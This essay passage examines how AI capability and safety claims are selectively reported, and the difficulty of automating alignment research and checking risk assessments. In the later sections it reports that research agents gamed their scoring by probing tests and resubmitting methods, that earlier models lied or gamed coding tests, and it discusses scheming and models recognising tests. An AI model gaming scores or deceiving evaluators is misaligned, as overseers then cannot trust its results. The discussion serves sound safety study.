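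The current evidence mostly suggests that developers choose checkable tests because open-ended research is difficult to evaluate. Costs alone would push them towards such tests, and AISLE's machine time shows how slow even simple experiments are. The evidence that commercial incentives also play a part is more circumstantial. It consists mainly of OpenAI's secrecy about FrontierMath's funding and the use of scores in marketing, neither of which shows that a developer turned down a better test.

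Records of rejected proposals would be more direct evidence. Epoch approached several funders about FrontierMath, and other groups have presumably approached developers with plans for open-ended tests. If developers often rejected plans that cost no more than the ones they funded, difficulty would be a poor explanation.

A charity or government could also test whether cost is the obstacle by paying specialists to grade every major model on private research tasks for two years, at no charge to the developers. If cost is the obstacle, developers would have good reason to take part and to use the grades in deciding what to train next. If they took part but still trained and advertised mainly for olympiad problems, the incentive explanation would look much stronger.

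## How results are selected before the public sees them

The developer usually decides which of its own results to publish, no matter who pays for the test. Suppose a company uses its research tool to diagnose why 20 catalysts stopped working, gets one right, and publishes only that case. Every sentence in the company's report could be true, but a chemist who read it would badly overestimate the tool. Readers can correct for this selective disclosure if they know the number of attempts, but developers often don't report it.

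### How much selection can do

Suppose a system writes papers that each have a 10% chance of acceptance, independently of one another. If the developer submits 20 of them, then

P(at least one acceptance) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Kirgis and colleagues raise this problem with blind peer review, since generating a paper is cheap and nobody has to disclose the rejections.

An acceptance is much weaker evidence of a system's ability when the developer reports only successes. Suppose a reader thinks a system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% success rate. If the developer submits one paper and it is accepted, the probability of the higher rate rises to 83%. If the developer submits 20 papers and announces only that at least one was accepted, the probability rises to just 53%, because a system with either rate would probably get at least one paper accepted.

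A developer can also test several versions of a model and report the best score. For ten equally good versions with independent, roughly normal errors,

expected best score ≈ true score + 1.54 × standard deviation of the test noise

For example, suppose every version would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and each is tested on its own random set of 200. Their scores would then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points.

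| Versions tested | Average inflation, in standard deviations | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65.3% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 66.9% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 67.8% |

If the developer retested the winner on new questions, it would score 60% on average. In practice the versions usually differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead would remain in a retest.

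### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case involves general-purpose chatbots, not research tools. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and could choose which one to publish. Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10, and the study found no privately tested versions from academic laboratories.

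To see how much luck matters, the team entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The leaderboard's operator, Arena, disputed much of this. It said that any company could test as many versions as it liked, capacity permitting, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also noted that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes its best score benefits from the random variation within those margins.

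The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in another they give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena replied that these numbers depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that would mean noise of about 5 points. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies noise of about 11 points if they are 95% intervals. With that much noise, the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 21 points. Noise shrinks as votes accumulate, so the advantage is probably small in the long run but large enough to move a model several places around its release, when it gets the most attention.

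Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, and The Decoder quotes it as calling optimisation for people's preferences "a positive thing". This defence is reasonable if the company releases the version that won, but Meta didn't quite do that. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that the Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

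Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and felt that one of them had been shown too rarely.

Arena has since fixed part of the problem. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that had private tests keeps a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes after release. Those votes should remove most of the luck from its score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. But companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and Arena still sends those scores only to the company. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time. Readers can trust the final score more than before, but they still can't see how many other versions the company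 tested.

### The enzyme system that 950 agents found

A scientific discovery is harder to retest than a chatbot. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

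Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents narrowed their search. They began with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. From these they chose 3,500 systems as candidates, and they wrote reports on 20 of them. The one Anthropic announced, called ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The repeats resemble the part of CRISPR that stores its guide sequences. When human scientists tested the system during a viral infection, the repeats produced distinct short RNA molecules, so the repeats probably have a function.

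In October, nobody yet knew what ART did. No experiment had shown that it edits genes, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented it as a possible new way to edit them. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Other biologists were annoyed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, one of them wrote in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

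Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had already found the pattern. He had used Claude heavily and kept unpublished analyses and thesis drafts in a private account. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding". He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

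Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times also published as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic didn't respond to CNN's later questions.

If Anthropic's denial is accurate, the match still has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's scientists may have known from the field which enzymes were promising and chosen the prompt and data accordingly. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors on Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. Or the Copenhagen team and the agents may have noticed the same pattern independently, as often happens in science. In that case Claude would still have made the find, though not first, and its agreement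 with a specialist would be rather good evidence of its ability.

A neutral expert could determine who was first by comparing Mestre's dated drafts with Anthropic's records. To find out how much the prompt contributed, Anthropic could publish it with the agents' logs, and someone could give the same prompt and data to other models. If most of those models put ART in their top 20, either the pattern was easy to spot or the prompt and data led directly to it.

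The 20 reports would also be useful. If only ART held up, the agents' judgement was less impressive than the announcement makes it seem, and if 15 held up, it was more impressive. Anthropic also released one agent's reaction, in which it described the DNA beside the gene as "spectacular". That remark was chosen from the output of 950 agents, so it is weak evidence of judgement unless readers also know how often the agents were equally excited about findings that turned out to be nothing.

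### A claim that the system card leaves out

Some announcements give outsiders even less to check. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers multiple weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this contribution in the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's tests and risks.

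GPT-5.6 Sol may well have saved the time despite the omission, since a system card isn't a full history of a model. But "helped" could mean that it ran experiments people had designed or that it chose the training method itself, which would be very different achievements. The saving also depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken otherwise. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know which decisions the model made, how much of its work people threw away, and whether OpenAI had tried the same thing on other projects where it didn't help.

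### Conjectures drawn at random

Researchers can choose the problems themselves and count every attempt, instead of asking developers to report their failures. Adamczewski (2026) argues in *OEIS Open* that announcements of AI proofs usually omit how many problems the system tried and how much help it had. His benchmark therefore uses a fixed set of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and a proof checker tests every answer. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of them (30%) with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200.

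The benchmark also shows how selection can distort costs. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each conjecture it resolved. But it also spent money on the 345 it didn't resolve, and most failed attempts probably ran up to the limit. If all of them did, then

cost per result = (147 × $10 + 345 × $50) ÷ 147 ≈ $127

which is still cheap for a theorem, but nearly 13 times the figure for successes alone.

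An AI model had picked these conjectures partly because they were good candidates for automated proof, so they weren't a random sample of mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026) comes closer to one. Its team collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, used AI models to remove those that were already settled, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, with access to the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the ones left over, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. Each later model could read the earlier attempts.

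| Attempt | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |
| All three | 200 | 70 | 55 | 62.5% |

GPT-6 Astra Pro has the lowest rate only because it was given the conjectures that the other two had already failed on. The median cost of an attempt was between $0.41 and $1.71.

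The team warns that 62.5% is not the share of open problems solved. A fresh copy of the same model checked each answer and accepted 84%, or about 105, but it may miss the same errors as the first copy. Many accepted answers were also less interesting than they sound. An AI reviewer classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as ones a specialist would routinely try. Some counterexamples worked only because the conjecture didn't state a condition that its authors had probably taken for granted. One, for example, was a graph with a single point. Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, though three of the nine used an independent argument.

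Knowing the number of attempts is only useful if readers also know where the problems came from. For example, the 9% rate behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts doesn't show that its model is worse than the ones in this study, because OpenAI chose different problems. Many conjectures in recent papers are ones that nobody has yet tried hard to prove.

The same design would work for the dying catalyst. An evaluator could draw 20 cases at random from a laboratory's list of failed catalysts, run the tool on each and publish all 20 reports. Judging the reports would cost much more than running a proof checker, but the company could no longer show only its best case.

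### Which remedy repairs which step

Selection can happen when a developer chooses what to try, decides what to publish, or describes how much people helped. No single remedy covers all three.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State the number of attempts | Readers can allow for luck | The developer decides what counts as an attempt |
| Register the test beforehand | The developer can't quietly change the measure or drop a bad result | It can run private trials first and register only the promising ones |
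| Publish the failures | Readers can see which problems the tool can't handle | Someone has to read and understand them |
| Record human help | Readers can see who made which decisions | Expertise behind a well-chosen question leaves little trace |
| Use outside testers | The developer doesn't control the test | The developer may still control what the tester can publish |
| Retest the winner | Removes most of the luck from a winning score | Readers still don't know how many versions lost |

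Reporting the number of attempts is the easiest remedy for selective reporting and probably does the most good for the effort. If a developer reports one acceptance from 20 submissions, readers can estimate a success rate of 5%, with a plausible range from almost zero to about 25%. But the developer also has to define an attempt. The AI Scientist had one success in three submissions, or one in about forty if every idea it proposed counts as an attempt. A developer should give both counts, since the larger one shows how much people filtered the results.

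Registration helps most when a test takes so much time or money that a developer can't easily rehearse it in private. A company could register a two-month trial on 20 catalysts, name the chemists who will judge the reports, and promise to publish the results whatever they are. Registering a ten-minute benchmark would help much less, since the company could run it a hundred times beforehand.

For the enzyme system, recording human help would be more useful than stating the number of attempts. Anthropic published the main numbers from its search, and the dispute is mostly about what its scientists contributed and what others already knew. Logs and prompts would partly show what the scientists contributed, but not what others already knew, because a model can't find unpublished work in the literature. An announcement of a new finding should therefore probably use "we found no earlier report"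 instead of "first".

Outside testing is the strongest remedy for selective reporting only if the tester can publish every result. Chatbot Arena was an outside tester from the start and collected millions of independent votes, but companies could still choose which of their scores the public saw.

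## Alignment research, where errors may have no safe outside test

A chemist who buys a research tool because of one carefully selected success will soon find out how good it is, because catalysts keep failing and each failure needs an explanation. Researchers in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, may not get this kind of correction. Their central question is whether a powerful model is safe to use. The direct test would be to give the model a chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, but nobody can run that test safely.

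Researchers therefore study substitutes. They put the model in situations that tempt it to lie, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, and build "model organisms", which are weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in new situations. Experts haven't agreed on which results would be enough, so the problem is ill-defined in much the same way as that of the dying catalyst. Unlike the chemist, who can test an explanation by trying clean gas, alignment researchers may have no safe way to check their conclusions directly.

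### Why developers want AI to do this research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the usual reason for automating alignment research. Making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of work, and there may be little time to do it if AI speeds up its own development. Human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI takes over the work of making models more capable while people still do all the safety work, they may not keep up.

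Carlsmith proposes that developers first build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. They would then have it do a great deal of that research to help them work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Building the AI researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could do the latter could also build the less capable researcher.

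### The argument that errors will go unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if the AI researchers aren't "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They imagine a series of agents, each more capable than the last. At every stage, people and the current agents study the next generation and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. The argument goes roughly like this:

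1. The assessment must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing it involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test shows about a stronger model.
3. Agents that learn from this judgement will repeat its errors, and reviewers who share it will miss them.
4. The errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the first sign of an overoptimistic assessment could be a catastrophe.
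6. Agents must therefore do these tasks well the first time, and nobody has a reliable way to train them to do so.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the fourth step. Training tends to favour errors that reviewers miss. Agents may produce so much research that people review it in a hurry, and some of the agents' arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes.

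The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Physicists could believe in the luminiferous aether for decades without hurting anybody, and experiments eventually corrected them. Alignment researchers may not have such a safe test, but they do get some feedback, because models also misbehave in small ways. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Leike's January 2026 essay, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed its coding tests. By the end of 2025, newer models did much better in audits, where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Simple changes to the training data had fixed some of the problems.

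This trial and error works as it should, but only on misbehaviour that shows up early and does little damage. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a model that behaves well in every test and badly once the stakes are high. Past successes would then make researchers more confident than they should be. The paper offers an argument for this concern but no estimate of how likely such a failure is.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

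Even if every study is sound as far as it goes, researchers can still combine the results badly. Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming in a new model. If the model really is scheming, each study has a 10% chance of missing it and giving a clean result. If the studies are independent, then

P(all ten mislead) = 0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, this is the "persona selection model", roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a model has absorbed from human writing. Suppose the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and that every study would miss the scheming if it were. Then

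P(all ten mislead) = 0.05 + 0.95 × q¹⁰

where q is the chance that a study misleads for reasons of its own. For each study to have the same 10% chance of misleading as before, q must be about 5.3%, which makes the second term negligible. The joint risk is therefore 5%, or 500 million times higher than in the independent case, although no single study has become less reliable.

The next table shows how this affects the estimate of a reader who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. The calculation assumes that a safe model always gets a clean result.

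| Evidence | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| No studies | 20% |
| One clean study | 2.4% |
| Ten clean studies with the shared theory | 1.2% |
| The same ten, plus one clean study that doesn't need the theory | 0.12% |
| Ten clean and independent studies | 1 in 40 billion |

After the first study, nine more that rely on the same theory only halve the risk, but adding a single study that doesn't rely on it then cuts the remaining risk by a factor of ten. The chemist would have the same problem with ten analyses of readings from one faulty sulfur sensor.

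The calculation is easy only because the example names the shared assumption, which may go unnoticed in a real body of research. Papers can share an AI author, a human reviewer's bias or a method, and a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them seem related. A developer could ask an agent to select a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's selection. Engineers who certify dangerous systems already map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help.

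Human researchers share assumptions too, so it is unclear how much worse AI makes the problem. Evaluators could measure this by giving the same research questions to several copies of one model, to models from different companies, and to separate human teams, then counting how often two members of the same group make the same mistake.

Correlated errors weaken the evidence for one generation, but they can also make a whole series of assessments less likely to contain a failure. Suppose each assessment in a series of 20 generations has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the same mistake would spoil either all 20 assessments or none of them, the chance is 2%.

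### What agents achieve when there is a score

Some alignment research does come with a score, and there the agents have done very well. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. This imitates the position of people who supervise an AI that is smarter than they are. The score is

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

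so 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked 800 hours in total and were free to invent new methods, but the difference is very large.

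The methods didn't always work in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects that the method drew out the model's own preferences badly, so the idea might still work at that scale.

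The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so an agent could change its answer to just one test example and learn the correct answer from whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the test. Limiting the number of submissions prevented the cheating only when the limit was very strict, around ten.

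### Better than 28 researchers, with some help from the rules

A second study, from August 2026, is closer to ordinary safety work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known failures, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes each, and shared the results. On each benchmark,

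share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.33. An agent therefore can't score well by improving only the easy benchmark. The evaluators also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

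For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, every human idea either scored zero or failed the check on general abilities.

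However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing a score, while the agents could test and revise theirs. For each failure, the agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods, while the researchers' is the best of about four ideas. If all the methods and ideas were equally good, luck alone would raise the top score among 150 by about 2.6 standard deviations of the scoring noise, and the top score among four by about 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A better comparison would let the researchers see their scores and keep working for a few days. A tie would still be impressive, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers received $150.

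The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research and checked the agents' code to confirm suspected cases, so the true rate could be higher.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of this work, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is the closest any experiment has come so far to one generation of models aligning the next. But the audit covered only those ten failures, so the result is only weak evidence that the model was safe in other ways.

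The title of the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the important condition "well-characterized", so the longer title is more accurate. In both studies, people had decided what to measure before the agents started. No agent in either study was asked to discover a failure that nobody had named, decide whether a benchmark reflected real danger, or combine conflicting evidence into a verdict on a whole model. Those are the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, and Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to them. The studies therefore refute the argument only if skill at the measured tasks carries over to the others, which is the same question raised in the general dispute about transfer.

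### Starting with the research that people can check

Carlsmith thinks that success on measurable problems can help with the rest, and sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they can use experiments or mathematics, even without a single score. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue. Carlsmith counts Einstein's work on relativity as normal science, despite its new concepts, because physicists could test its predictions. People have judged the first two kinds well and the third much less well, as the state of philosophy suggests.

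Much alignment research is normal science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to judge conceptual work. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, would then try to reach the same results with the model's help. Or somebody could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps readers find them.

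Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments, using tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't. They also propose that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to catch them with help from agents. The two sides therefore agree on much of what to do next, but they differ on how widely the results would apply. A method that works for string theory might not work for deciding whether the next model is scheming, and there is no known answer to that question to check the method against.

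They also disagree about breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, which is the idea behind many proposals for supervising capable AI. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about it for research at the level of human experts. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a different model. The answers would also be probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods don't combine those well.

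Carlsmith grants that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, and that a developer who gets one wrong may not have a second chance. The proposed order still seems sensible, since people would at least make the final judgement with better-tested tools. That order reduces unchecked judgement but can't eliminate it.

### Leike's optimism and a reply to it

Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote the weak-to-strong study, is more confident. He argues in his essay that people will be able to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing, because it will be working in their own field. If the model has poor taste in research questions, it can try many, and people can keep the interesting results and have models replicate them many times. But while replication would expose lucky results, it would not expose a misunderstanding that every run shares, as with the ten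 studies that relied on one theory. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks, although they were a focus of its research on supervising AI for much of 2025.

One reader objected in a comment under the essay that unclear judgements aren't confined to a few tasks that people could pick out and check. Even an agent that writes code for a well-defined experiment has to decide what to plot and which patterns to mention. Human scientists cope because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. A field that relied on a few closely related models would lose some of that protection.

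Leike replied that people will go on evaluating the important results for some time, so they can notice shared errors and adjust the agents' instructions. He added that most of the small judgement calls arguably don't matter much. That is probably true, but a reviewer doesn't know which ones matter. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra produced a false finding because of a minor technical choice, setting the token budget too low. Researchers could measure how common this is by changing one small decision at a time in some finished projects and counting how often the conclusion changes.

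### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a real example of an overall safety assessment. It rates the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of its 186 pages. One of the eight main claims in the report's section on misalignment is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests.

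Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the direct tests and the good record of earlier models could both be misleading for the same reason. The four lines of support would then be much weaker evidence than four independent ones. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which is hardly an independent check either.

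METR reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

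Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. A model that can't do much damage is fairly safe whatever its goals. Limited capability is also the part of this argument that evaluators can test most directly, although a model might hide what it can do. But this reassurance will stop holding as models improve, so the verdict on the July models is little evidence of how safe their successors are.

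Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

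METR's increased access did not give readers more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions.

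Time won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose a reader thinks that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After a year without one,

P(risk is 1%) = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%

so the quiet year has told the reader almost nothing. About 24 quiet years would be needed to reach 90%, and developers will have replaced the models many times by then.

A faster approach is to test the assessors. Carlsmith mentions an experiment on whether auditors could detect hidden objectives in language models. A developer could extend this to whole risk assessments by secretly giving some models a harmful hidden goal and asking its own risk team and METR to assess them alongside ordinary models. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so finding them would be only mildly reassuring. But if the assessors rated half of the altered models as low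 risk, readers would know not to rely much on later low-risk ratings.
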